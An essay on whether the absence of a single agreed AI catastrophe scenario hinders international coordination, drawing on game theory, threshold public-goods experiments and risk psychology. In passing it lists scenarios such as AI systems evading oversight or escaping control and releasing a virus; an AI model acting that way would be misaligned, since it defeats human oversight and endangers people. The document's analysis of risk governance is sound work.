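# Does the lack of one agreed catastrophe scenario hold back international coordination on AI risk?

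## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Since 2023, many AI researchers and company executives have warned that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Governments have responded with summits, declarations and talks, but little of this is binding. According to Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, most existing efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and few constrain the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The usual explanations are rivalry between the United States and China, the money at stake, and the difficulty of checking what another country's laboratories are doing. A less familiar explanation is that people who talk about AI risk have no single catastrophe in mind, and governments struggle to unite against a danger that each pictures differently.

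The strongest form of the claim is that states will jointly restrain a valuable technology if, and only if, they share a picture of the disaster they want to avoid. Two precedents make this plausible. In 1983 scientists published the prediction that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would cause a "nuclear winter", blocking sunlight, cooling the continents and destroying harvests far from the fighting. Within a decade the United States and the Soviet Union had signed treaties to cut their arsenals. In 1985 scientists reported the ozone hole, a seasonal thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica, and soon traced it to chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which phased those chemicals out. There are many proposed AI disasters, but none that everyone accepts. If the strong claim is right, this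 is the main reason no treaty limits frontier AI, and agreeing on one scenario would remove most of the obstacles to one.

### Who makes the claim

Hardly anyone makes the whole claim, but parts of it appear in several places. The most prominent is a remark by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post soon had more than 115 million views. In another post that month, Coxon admitted needing to work on explaining how exactly AI would end humanity, and added, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

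The Associated Press quoted that remark on 23 September in a story that ABC News carried as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). The story then listed some scenarios: a nuclear war that AI provokes, an engineered disease, AI systems that evade oversight, and the old thought experiment in which machines turn the Earth into paper clip factories. The complaint about vagueness is older than Coxon's post. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A New York Times article, reprinted in the Oman Observer, called it the latest in a series of warnings "notably light on details".

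Some people who already take the risk seriously have the same trouble. In *Seeking Tangible Examples of AI Catastrophes*, the forum contributor clifford.banes (2024) found the urgency of AI risk hard to grasp without a picture of the catastrophe, and suspected that this put many others off too, based on conversations with colleagues, friends and family. clifford.banes asked for stories of about 500 words, vivid enough for *The New York Times* or Fox News. Each story had to explain what the AI system was for, how its behaviour went wrong, how it physically killed people, why nobody could stop it, and why thoughtful designers might have missed the problem.

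Such stories already existed. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024) described several for the Future of Life Institute that February, and the post lists a Future of Life resource, probably this one, among those that are not succinct, tangible or compelling enough. *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, edited by Dakara and Pfau, indexes many more, but no single story has become the one that most people know.

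Coxon and clifford.banes were both talking about persuading individuals. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, comes closest to extending the point to states. Dong Ting, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, asks why experts and officials from rival countries agree at conferences that AI may threaten human survival and then go straight back to competing. Dong answers that nuclear weapons have stark and objective dangers such as blast and fallout, whereas AI is a "blank canvas" because nobody can prove to everyone else whether the greatest risk is mass unemployment, algorithmic discrimination or a takeover by superintelligent machines. Each power therefore describes the risk in the way that suits it. The United States stresses existential danger from frontier models, which makes its own companies essential partners in controlling them. Europe stresses ethics and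 trustworthiness, where it can extend its experience of regulating data. China describes AI safety as a global public good, a framing that challenges Western dominance.

Dong's diagnosis fits the strong claim well, but the remedy does not. Dong considers a unified framework for AI risk "neither achievable nor necessary" and would rather see different models of governance compete and learn from one another. The diagnosis also raises the possibility that states disagree about the danger because they are competing. In that case, their rivalry explains the lack of an agreed scenario, and supplying one would not reduce the rivalry.

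### Scenarios, warning shots and coordination

A canonical scenario is one named, easily pictured account of a catastrophe that most governments and publics accept as the thing to prevent. It has five marks:

- a name, so that a minister and a newspaper reader can refer to the same thing;
- an image;
- one causal mechanism, leading from an activity that governments could limit to the harm;
- harm to all parties, including whichever of them caused it;
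- acceptance by rivals, who might otherwise dismiss it as the other side's propaganda.

Many accounts of AI catastrophe have some of these marks. The paper clip factories have a name and an image, but they remain a thought experiment. A more serious account can lack both. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) defines a catastrophic threat model as a rigorous exploration of particular mechanisms by which AI could lead to catastrophe. He develops one in which disinformation, concentrated wealth and power, and other harms worsen each other until together they cause or constitute a catastrophe. Such an account may be right, but it would be very hard to draw. A complex threat can still have an image, however. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, likens AI's disruption of global systems to nuclear winter because both involve uncertain and complex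 cascades.

Acceptance by rivals is the most demanding criterion for a canonical scenario, and it can make the claim circular. If a scenario counts as canonical only once rivals have agreed to act on it, every canonical scenario will come with an agreement. Levy, Young and Zurn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, warn of a similar trap in research on international rules, where a scholar may infer that a rule exists from how states behave and then use the rule to explain that behaviour. A test can avoid this by looking for acceptance of the scenario before bargaining starts, and separately from acceptance of any obligation. Statements by scientists and officials on both sides would be sufficient evidence, provided they accept the mechanism and the scale of the harm.

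A warning shot is a real event, short of catastrophe, that makes a larger future danger seem credible, whereas a scenario is imagined or modelled. Nuclear winter was a scenario, while the ozone hole was a measured event that also gave people a picture of worse to come. Usage varies a good deal. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) cites a definition that requires a warning shot to be a global catastrophe itself, and distinguishes it from a "fire alarm", an event that creates common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable. The looser meaning is more useful for AI because it includes the AI incidents of 2026, which fell far short of global disaster.

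Some people expect actual crises, rather than scenarios, to bring about international coordination. Chatham House argues that international regimes have "rarely emerged from foresight alone". It cites the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 and the financial crisis of 2008 as failures that turned experts' long-standing worries into problems that governments could act on. On this view, a more vivid forecast would achieve little, and the priority is to prepare for a crisis.

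International coordination means states adjusting their conduct together, and it ranges from talks and incident hotlines to binding, verified treaties. *After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984) distinguishes this kind of cooperation from harmony, in which each government's self-interested policy happens to suit the others without any adjustment. For example, if two countries tighten security at their AI laboratories because each fears theft, both may be safer, but this is harmony because neither changed its policy to accommodate the other. Cooperation requires governments to adjust to what others want or can be expected to want, which Keohane notes they can do without formal bargaining.

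If a catastrophe scenario leads states to sign an agreement, that counts as coordination only if the agreement also changes what they do. Levy and colleagues use the term "dead letter regimes" for explicit rules on which actors' expectations have not converged, and they mention the many truces in Bosnia as a case that casts doubt on counting written rules alone.

### From a scenario to an agreement

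For a scenario to lead to a treaty, people first have to notice it, and enough of them have to believe it. Officials in rival governments have to believe the danger is real and know that their counterparts believe it too. That shared belief then has to change what governments want, either because leaders reconsider how much restraint would benefit their country or because the public demands action. Governments negotiate only after this, and they may still fail to reach an agreement.

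Levy and colleagues divide roughly the same path into three broader stages. During agenda formation, an issue acquires a frame and rises to the top of the international agenda. Institutional choice covers the negotiations that lead to agreed terms, and operationalization puts those terms into practice. They find that people who develop and spread ideas are particularly prominent during agenda formation, while those who broker deals matter more during institutional choice. Since a scenario is an idea, it would probably matter most early on and less once governments are negotiating terms.

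They also observe that states often take two decades or more to agree on a regime. AI catastrophe has been on summit agendas only since 2023, so coordination is hardly late by that standard. People worry about delay because the technology is moving fast.

Any step in the chain can fail, and the chain need not start with a scenario. Coxon's warning drew attention without one. Fortune (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A separate Fortune (2026) article attributes the response to timing. American opinion had turned against data centers in February and March 2026, so the warning reached an already hostile public, whereas the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had no such backlash to draw on when he left Google in 2023. This is one episode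 in one country, and a senator's promise is far from a treaty, but it suggests that a warning can get attention, and even create some political demand, without a specific scenario.

Shared belief is harder to find. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who give a probability of "doom" mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Two governments could both say they are alarmed about doom but have different dangers in mind, and those dangers might call for different rules.

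Even a belief that everyone shares may not change their incentives. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AI race in which a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares the two positions. A warning shot that makes everyone fear disaster more then does little to slow the race, unless it leads to something that changes the payoffs, such as liability rules. This result depends on the model's assumption that the winner takes nearly everything, but it shows why belief and incentives have to be separate links.

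### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

The claim has three versions, which differ greatly in strength. An agreed scenario may be necessary for coordination, so that states never coordinate without one. It may be sufficient, so that states reliably reach agreement once they share one. Or it may only help, making agreement more likely, faster or stronger.

The necessity version of the claim would be refuted by one clear case in which rival states made binding commitments about a dangerous and useful technology without a shared picture of disaster. A fisheries agreement would not be enough, because a defender of the claim could reply that AI is more abstract and far more valuable. Levy and colleagues give a general reason to expect counterexamples. They argue that international regimes form in several different ways and that the search for necessary conditions is likely to prove "relatively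 fruitless".

A narrower version of the claim is less open to that objection. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that global coordination with uniform standards and binding enforcement would require states to converge on shared threat models, which is unrealistic while they mistrust each other. It adds that bilateral arrangements and pilots in single sectors can start without this convergence. A shared scenario might then be necessary for a strict global treaty but irrelevant to a hotline. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a related view from Boudreaux and colleagues, who think a multilateral agreement is unlikely until the major powers develop a shared understanding of "AI stability" and of the benefits of restraint. This requirement is slightly different, because rivals could agree on how AI might upset the balance between them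 without agreeing on any one catastrophe.

Cases in which rivals accepted a scenario and still reached no agreement count against the sufficiency version, which holds that an agreed scenario is enough to produce coordination. Probably nobody holds this version without qualification. The version worth testing is that an agreed scenario is the only thing missing for coordination on AI. If that were true, we would expect governments to be willing to bind themselves and able to check on each other, but unable to agree on what to forbid. If governments already consider the danger grave and race anyway, something else is preventing coordination. Dong's account of the conferences looks more like this second case, although Dong also thinks the apparent consensus hides disagreement about what the risk is.

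The claim that a scenario merely helps is the easiest version to believe and the hardest to refute, because a single exception doesn't disprove it. Testing it requires detailed evidence from particular cases, together with experiments and surveys on whether a clearer or more vivid danger changes what people do. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the evidence from individual cases by how much it can prove. Failing a "hoop" test eliminates an explanation, but passing does not confirm it. For example, the scenario can only have caused a policy change if leaders heard of it before they changed the policy. Passing a "smoking-gun" test confirms an explanation, while failing only weakens it. Minutes in which a leader gives up a position and cites the scenario as the reason would come close to passing. A memoir that praises the scenario years later is a "straw in the wind",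 or weak support that doesn't settle the question, since everyone has a reason to improve the story of how a successful treaty came about.

Collier also insists on careful description before discussing causes. His example is Nina Tannenwald's research on the "nuclear taboo", the idea that horror at the bombings of 1945 shaped later American decisions not to use nuclear weapons. Tannenwald had to establish that people felt this horror, how widespread it was, and that it amounted to a taboo. Research on a catastrophe scenario needs the same groundwork, because the scenario's fame today is poor evidence that negotiators believed it at the time.

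The choice of cases matters as much as the quality of the documents. Studying only famous treaties that followed famous scenarios will make scenarios look powerful, so the comparison has to include agreements that states reached without a scenario and scenarios that led to no agreement. AI alone cannot settle the question because it has no agreed scenario and no strict global treaty, as we would expect if the claim were true, but it also has the geopolitical deadlock and weak institutions that Chatham House blames for the lack of cooperation. It is more informative to study cases where rivals shared a picture of the disaster and still mistrusted each other, or agreed on limits without a shared picture.

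## How a shared catastrophe changes the incentives to cooperate

A government may believe in a catastrophe, know that its rivals believe in it too, and still find that holding back is not in its interest, because that depends on what the other governments do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, is therefore the natural tool. Economists can also use it to build such situations in a laboratory. Every player there accepts the same disaster from the start, so these experiments are a good way to see how much agreement on a scenario can achieve on its own.

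### Prisoner's dilemmas, assurance games and focal points

Suppose two states can each restrain their AI developers or race. If both restrain them, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Both therefore race and get 1, though both would get 3 if they restrained their developers. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. Promises help little, because each state would still do better by breaking its promise.

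Now suppose that a state racing alone could cause a disaster that would also hit it, and that this risk lowers its payoff from 4 to 2. Each state then does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is to restrain itself or to race. This is an assurance game (economists usually use the broader term "coordination game"), in which each party wants to cooperate if it expects the others to. With these payoffs, a state should restrain itself if it thinks the other is at least as likely to restrain itself as to race. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes a climate version, in which a large emitter has a selfish reason to cut its emissions if it is confident enough that others will cut theirs and that its own cuts would then prevent a catastrophe.

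A catastrophe that harms everyone, including whoever causes it, can thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but each state still needs to expect the other to cooperate. Suppose American and Chinese intelligence agencies each conclude, in secret, that racing would be disastrous even if only one country did it. Each government would now hold back if the other did, but each suspects that the other regards talk of disaster as propaganda. If each therefore puts the chance that the other will hold back below one half, both race, even though they hold the same belief about the danger. They lack common knowledge of the danger, which requires each to know that the other knows, to know that the other knows this, and so on. A joint public statement by scientists from both countries could create that common knowledge even if it contained nothing new to either government.

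Common knowledge of a danger doesn't determine how to respond to it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how people choose the same option without talking. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two hadn't arranged a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When 42 people had to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching an unseen partner, 36 named heads. Heads is no better than tails, but it is a focal point, an option people choose without bargaining because each expects the others to choose it.

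Schelling applied the idea of focal points to limits in war. Armies can keep to a rule of "no gas" without negotiating it, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and when. Horror at gas may make soldiers want a limit, but zero makes a good limit because it stands out from every other amount. The focal point in this example is a rule about conduct. A catastrophe scenario is a focal point only in a looser sense, as the danger that everyone expects everyone else to guard against.

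That could still matter a great deal if governments would otherwise divide their efforts among too many dangers. Suppose ten states can contribute 5 units of restraint each, and averting either of two dangers takes 50 units. If five states guard against engineered pandemics and five against AI systems that escape control, each effort gets 25 units and both fail. Corazzini and Marini (2022), in *Focal points in multiple threshold public goods games*, pooled 15,936 individual observations from four experiments on a similar problem, where donors choose among charitable projects that each need a minimum sum. They treat coordination as the central difficulty once the number of projects grows, and look for the features that make one project focal. This is probably the best theoretical argument for wanting a single AI scenario. The argument is weaker if the same measures, such as better security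 at AI laboratories, protect against several dangers at once.

### Ten states and one disaster

A slightly larger example shows what a scenario would have to contain. Ten states can each contribute units of restraint, losing 1 for each unit, and a disaster would make each of them lose 20. They all know that 50 units in total will avert the disaster and that anything less will not. A state that expects the other nine to contribute 5 units each will also contribute 5, because contributing less would let the disaster happen. This is an equilibrium, since no state can gain by changing its contribution alone. But a state that expects the others to contribute nothing would have to contribute all 50 units to avert a loss of 20, so it also contributes nothing. This is an equilibrium too, and it leaves every state 15 worse off. Which of the two occurs depends on what the states expect each other to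 contribute.

A state has to be fairly confident that the others will pay. Suppose it thinks each of the other nine is equally likely to pay its 5, independently of the rest, and that a single missing payment makes the effort fail. Paying is worthwhile only if the chance that all nine pay is at least a quarter, because a quarter of 20 is 5. That takes about 86% confidence in each of them. At 80% confidence, the chance that all nine pay is only 13%, so even a state that fully believes in the disaster will keep its money.

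The catastrophe threshold is the level of an activity beyond which disaster follows, measured here as the total restraint needed to stay safe. Suppose ten states would each lose 20 in a disaster, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100 units. Each extra unit of restraint then lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 0.20 to each state and 2 to all ten together, but costs the state that provides it 1. As a group, the states do best by providing all 100 units, 10 each, which removes the danger. But each state does better by providing none, whatever the others do, so they provide nothing and almost certainly lose 20 each. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, even though every state believes in the disaster, knows how bad it would be and knows that the others believe in it.

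When the range of possible thresholds is centred on 50, a unit is worth 20 divided by the width of that range to the state that buys it. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 45 and 55, the unit is worth 2, and restraint is in the state's interest as long as the others do their part. If the range runs from 30 to 70, the unit is worth only 0.50. The dividing line is a width of 20, from 40 to 60, where a unit is worth exactly its cost of 1. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) derives a general formula for the widest range at which cooperation can survive, X / (c − b), where X is each state's loss from the disaster, c is the cost of a unit, and b is any direct benefit the unit brings its buyer apart from averting the disaster.

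Uncertainty about the size of the loss is much less damaging to cooperation. Suppose each state would lose either 10 or 30 in a disaster, with equal odds. The average loss is still 20, so a risk-neutral state, which cares only about averages, still pays its 5 toward a known threshold of 50. Any other state would too, because even the smaller loss exceeds 5. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, proves the general result for risk-neutral countries and offers the Millennium Bug as an example, since people knew the date on which computers might fail but not how much harm would follow.

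A scenario might still help by convincing governments that they stand to lose more than they thought. In the ten-state example, if each state stood to lose more than 100 instead of 20, it would gain more from a unit of restraint than it gave up, even if the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 100. Each state would then restrain itself whatever the others did. People who think AI could kill everyone could reasonably put the loss far above any such figure. Barrett discusses a similar argument by the economist Martin Weitzman, in which the possible losses from climate change have no upper limit, and notes that on those assumptions every country should act at once without waiting for the rest.

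When losses are finite, however, even slight uncertainty about the threshold can greatly increase the loss needed to sustain an agreement. In one of Barrett's examples, twenty countries have to cut emissions by 600 units in total, and each further cut costs more than the last. If they know the figure exactly, a loss of about 421 per country is enough to sustain an agreement that removes the danger. If the figure could be anything from 590 to 610, the loss has to be about 8,700 per country. Hoping that a frightening enough scenario will overcome this uncertainty means relying on governments to believe in losses of that size and give them full weight.

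### Experiments with a known target

In 2008 the evolutionary biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the experiment that most later studies copy. They put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90% chance of losing everything. Paying €2 every round would leave each player with a certain €20 if everyone did it, while paying nothing would leave each with €4 on average if nobody paid. Only five of the ten groups reached the target. When the chance of loss was 50%, one group in ten succeeded, and when it was 10%, none did. At 10%, paying nothing was the better choice because it left a player with €36 on average.

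The fall in success matters for AI, where the probability of disaster is disputed, because people who consider a scenario possible but unlikely have little reason to contribute to protection. The failures at a 90% risk are more puzzling. Barrett attributes them to the ban on communication between players, and argues that a treaty should make the disaster easy to avoid. Suppose all six players sign a treaty to pay €20 each. If one leaves, the other five do best to pay €16.80 each, or €84 in total, which leaves a gap of €36 that the deserter would just be willing to fill. The deserter would end up with €4 instead of €20, so in this game fear of the disaster keeps players in the treaty, as penalties do in other treaties.

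Other experiments support this reading. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe a version by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three players in each group pay the maximum for three rounds and the other three pay nothing. Groups that could not announce their plans kept to that pattern afterwards. When players could make non-binding announcements of what they intended to pay, the richer ones signalled that they would make up the difference, and the groups became much more likely to succeed.

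### What an uncertain threshold did

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) compared the effects of not knowing the threshold and not knowing the damage. Their 2014 experiment reused two of those treatments and added three more to find out how narrow the uncertainty has to be. The five treatments involved 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten.

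Each player had €11 to spend on up to twenty poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05. If the group missed the threshold, each player lost €15. Players first made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of their own contributions, then contributed once. With these numbers, the formula implies that the range of possible thresholds must be narrower than 15.8 chips for cooperation to work, so a range of 145 to 155 should allow cooperation but a range of 140 to 160 should not.

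| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Average group contribution | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed at almost exactly the level of uncertainty the formula predicted. When the range was 145 to 155, the six groups without full safety still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. When it was 140 to 160, no group reached even the bottom of the range. In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 test, uncertainty about the damage made no difference to collective action.

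As the range widened, the players' average pledge rose slightly, from 14.7 chips to 15.8, and their average proposal for the group rose from about 152 to 166, but their average contribution fell by half. Anyone who saw only the proposals and pledges would have concluded that the most uncertain groups were the most committed. This is a reason to be careful with declarations about AI catastrophe, which may show that governments share a fear without showing that it has changed their incentives.

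In theory, the groups beyond the dividing line should have given nothing, yet they still gave between 77 and 117 chips on average. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the first ten chips cost only €0.10 each, and with a range of 100 to 200, most players contributed either nothing or exactly those ten. Hurlstone and colleagues report that in Barrett and Dannenberg's (2013) comparison of "gradual" and "dangerous" climate change, players who faced a threshold in an unknown place cooperated more than players who faced no threshold. A vague catastrophe seems to be enough to make people take cheap precautions, but not the expensive ones that would avert it.

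### Later replications

Governments watch each other for years, so a single round of play is a poor model of diplomacy. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore returned to Milinski's ten-round game, with 240 people from the University of Western Australia in forty groups of six. Each player had $40, and a group that missed the threshold lost 90% of what it had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Two other sets of groups also started with the $0–$240 range but learned halfway through, without advance notice, that it had narrowed to $84–$156 for one set and $108–$132 for the other.

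The average chance of avoiding disaster was 90% with a known threshold and 42% with the wide range. Narrowing the range to $84–$156 did not help (38%). Narrowing it to $108–$132 sharply raised contributions in the second half of the game and raised the chance of success to 61%, but with ten groups per treatment the improvement in success was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, used the same known threshold and the same wide range. Every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and the average chance of success was again about 42% when it did not. Players did worst when they did not even know the odds of different thresholds.

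An uncertain threshold also hurt cooperation in these experiments, but much less than in Magdeburg, where success fell to almost nothing. Groups with the wide range contributed about $101 on average, compared with a self-interested amount of about $11 in Hurlstone and colleagues' model. Repeated play probably helped, because players could see whether the others kept their word and respond, though the studies differ in other ways too. Still, the claim that cooperation collapses without a known threshold is too strong for situations in which the parties meet repeatedly.

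The narrow-range groups also showed a drawback of focal points: the number that is easiest to agree on may be too low to be safe. These groups could have made themselves completely safe by paying $132, or $22 each. Their proposals centred on $120, a round number in the middle of the range, which left a 50% chance of disaster. Only two groups in ten reached $132, though it would have cost each player only about $2 more.

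In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti tested whether smaller shocks along the way would help groups reach a shared target. They ran ninety groups of six students at the University of Nottingham. Each student had £40, and each group had a known target of £120. In some groups, every player lost £1 each time the group fell behind schedule. In others, the losses grew from £1 to £4, £8 and £16. Contributions rose around the rounds in which a loss threatened, then fell back. About the same proportion of groups reached the target with the shocks as without them.

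This result seems to weaken the hope that a warning shot will bring governments together, but it applies better to governments that already believe in the danger than to those that need convincing. The players already knew that missing the target carried a 90% chance of ruin, so the experiment didn't test whether losses can convince doubters, which is the main thing a warning shot is supposed to do.

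Milinski and Innocenti attribute the failures to who was in each group. They call players who paid less than £20 "extortioners", because the others had to cover the shortfall or lose everything. About 35% of the players fell into this class, and groups with more of them were more likely to miss the target. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) goes too far in describing them as a fixed type whom nobody can discipline, since the label covers someone who paid £18, and players had no way to punish each other. But refusing to contribute can still push others to pay more, even when everyone knows the threshold. If seven of the ten states in the earlier example refused, the other three would still prefer paying 16.67 each to losing 20, so a state that expects this has a reason to refuse first.

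### What a vivid picture leaves out

The players in all these experiments had most of what an agreed scenario is meant to provide. They faced one disaster, knew how much they would lose, and knew that everyone else was playing under the same rules. Yet the share of groups that succeeded ranged from all to none, depending on how likely the loss was, whether players knew the threshold, and whether they could communicate. This is strong evidence against the claim that an agreed scenario is sufficient for coordination. A scenario may still help, since players who had never heard of the disaster would have had no reason to contribute.

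Governments can have a vivid picture of a catastrophe without knowing the threshold that would trigger it. A minister who reads a convincing story about an AI system that escapes control and releases a virus learns what the disaster might look like, but not whether it would take a system twice as capable as today's or a hundred times as capable. Nor are there agreed odds for the possible thresholds, and players in the experiments did worst under that condition. More detail in the story would not help unless it also narrowed the range of possible thresholds. A less memorable account that tied the danger to something governments can measure might do more for cooperation.

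Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that when the threshold for catastrophe is too uncertain to deter free riding, countries need to create their own penalties, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it. A red line on AI capabilities could work in this way, with the parties choosing a limit because there is no known natural threshold. They would then have to enforce the limit themselves, since the threat of disaster would not be enough to ensure compliance.

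### From students to states

All of this evidence comes from games played for about the price of a meal or two. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviewed 165 sources on such games. In 92 of the studies all the players were students, and only 21 drew on groups of direct interest, such as policymakers or people who work in sectors that climate change affects. Two studies found that players' cooperation in a game may be a poor guide to their willingness to buy real carbon credits.

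It is hard to say whether officials would respond differently. Guntermann and Lenz's *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* reports that Kertzer compared parallel experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens, and that only 19 of 162 differences in how the two groups responded were statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about using players who are not officials, but it does not show that a government, with its ministries, companies and elections, behaves like any one of the people in it.

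The design of the games is a bigger concern than who played them. In some respects it makes cooperation look harder than it is. Only 17 of the studies that Martin and colleagues reviewed let players communicate, whereas governments communicate almost constantly. Cooperation on AI may also be easier because fewer countries are involved. Barrett finds that cooperation can survive an uncertain threshold if the loss is very large, the uncertainty is very small and there are few countries. Climate change meets these conditions poorly. Frontier AI involves only a handful of leading states and perhaps an enormous loss, but the uncertainty is large.

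In other respects the games make cooperation look too easy. Nearly all of them begin before any player has added to the danger, while governments would have to restrain an AI race that is already under way. Players mostly give money to a fund, which may feel different from giving up a profitable activity. The games usually have a single threshold between safety and ruin, so we can learn little from them about accumulative risk, the harm that builds up from many smaller disruptions. They also add everyone's contributions together, so one player can make up for another's shortfall. With AI, one reckless developer might cause the disaster however careful the others were.

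The comparison between treatments carries over to treaties better than the success rates do. An uncertain threshold weakens cooperation because of the arithmetic of who contributes and who benefits, which doesn't depend on the players being students or the stakes being small. But the success of eight out of ten groups in Magdeburg is no reason to expect eight out of ten treaties to succeed.

The games also leave out the advantage of getting ahead. A student who kept a €1 chip saved the same euro whether or not the other nine kept theirs. A government that goes on developing frontier AI while its rivals stop might gain a decisive lead, so the reward for defecting could be greatest when everyone else is cooperating. In the ten-state example with a known threshold, a state that withholds its 5 units saves 5 but loses 20 in the disaster. It would gain by defecting only if the lead were worth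 more than 15 to it, and it could benefit from the lead only if it survived the disaster.

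## What vivid scenarios do to public opinion

The students in these experiments accepted the disaster because it was in the rules. Real voters need persuading, and their alarm is one way a scenario could change what a government wants. Psychologists have studied for fifty years why some dangers seem more likely than others. Their results support the idea that a danger has to be easy to picture, but give much less support to the idea that everyone has to picture the same one.

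### Why a detailed story seems likely

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this the availability heuristic. In one experiment, people heard a list of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. When Tversky and Kahneman asked which sex had more names, 80 of 99 people chose the one with the famous names.

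Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, so people have to imagine one. John Carroll found in 1978 that just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning rated his chances higher than people who imagined Gerald Ford winning did.

Trying and failing to imagine a danger can make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, while others read about obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about it did. Those who tried to imagine the obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. This is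 good evidence for the concern behind Coxon's remark that AI scenarios are hard to convey, because an audience that tries and fails to picture the disaster may end up less worried than before.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less probable, because each detail also has to come true. People often miss this. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the year ahead. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and others the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together, even though two events can't be more probable together than either is alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction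 fallacy. The invasion made the forecast more convincing because it gave a reason for the break.

The stories that clifford.banes asked for would exploit the same tendency. Each added step would make a story more persuasive but less likely to come true exactly as told. It would also give sceptics another claim to refute, and they could then treat the whole danger as refuted.

### Why several routes can seem likelier than one

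Research on "unpacking" suggests that a list of routes to disaster should worry people more than a single route, contrary to the idea that many proposed routes weaken concern. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge the probability of a description, so the same event can seem more or less likely depending on how much of it the description spells out. In their theory, each description has "support", which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), where s is the support. Breaking a general description into specific parts usually increases its support, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked.

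For example, suppose someone gives "an AI catastrophe" a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 4. They then put the probability of a catastrophe at 1/5, or 20%. If reading a list of engineered viruses, attacks on power grids and systems that escape control raises their support for a catastrophe to 2, their estimate rises to 2/6, or 33%, even though they have learned nothing new about AI.

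Tversky and Koehler tested the theory by asking 120 Stanford students how likely various causes were to account for a randomly chosen death. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%, but the separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32% and the separate estimates added up to 53%. The increase is usually smaller when people give one estimate for the whole list.

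Leaving out some of the ways a disaster could happen can also make the danger seem smaller. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. With the full diagram, people assigned about 8% of the probability to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several branches, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. A public that knows one AI scenario very well may likewise forget the others and underestimate the total risk.

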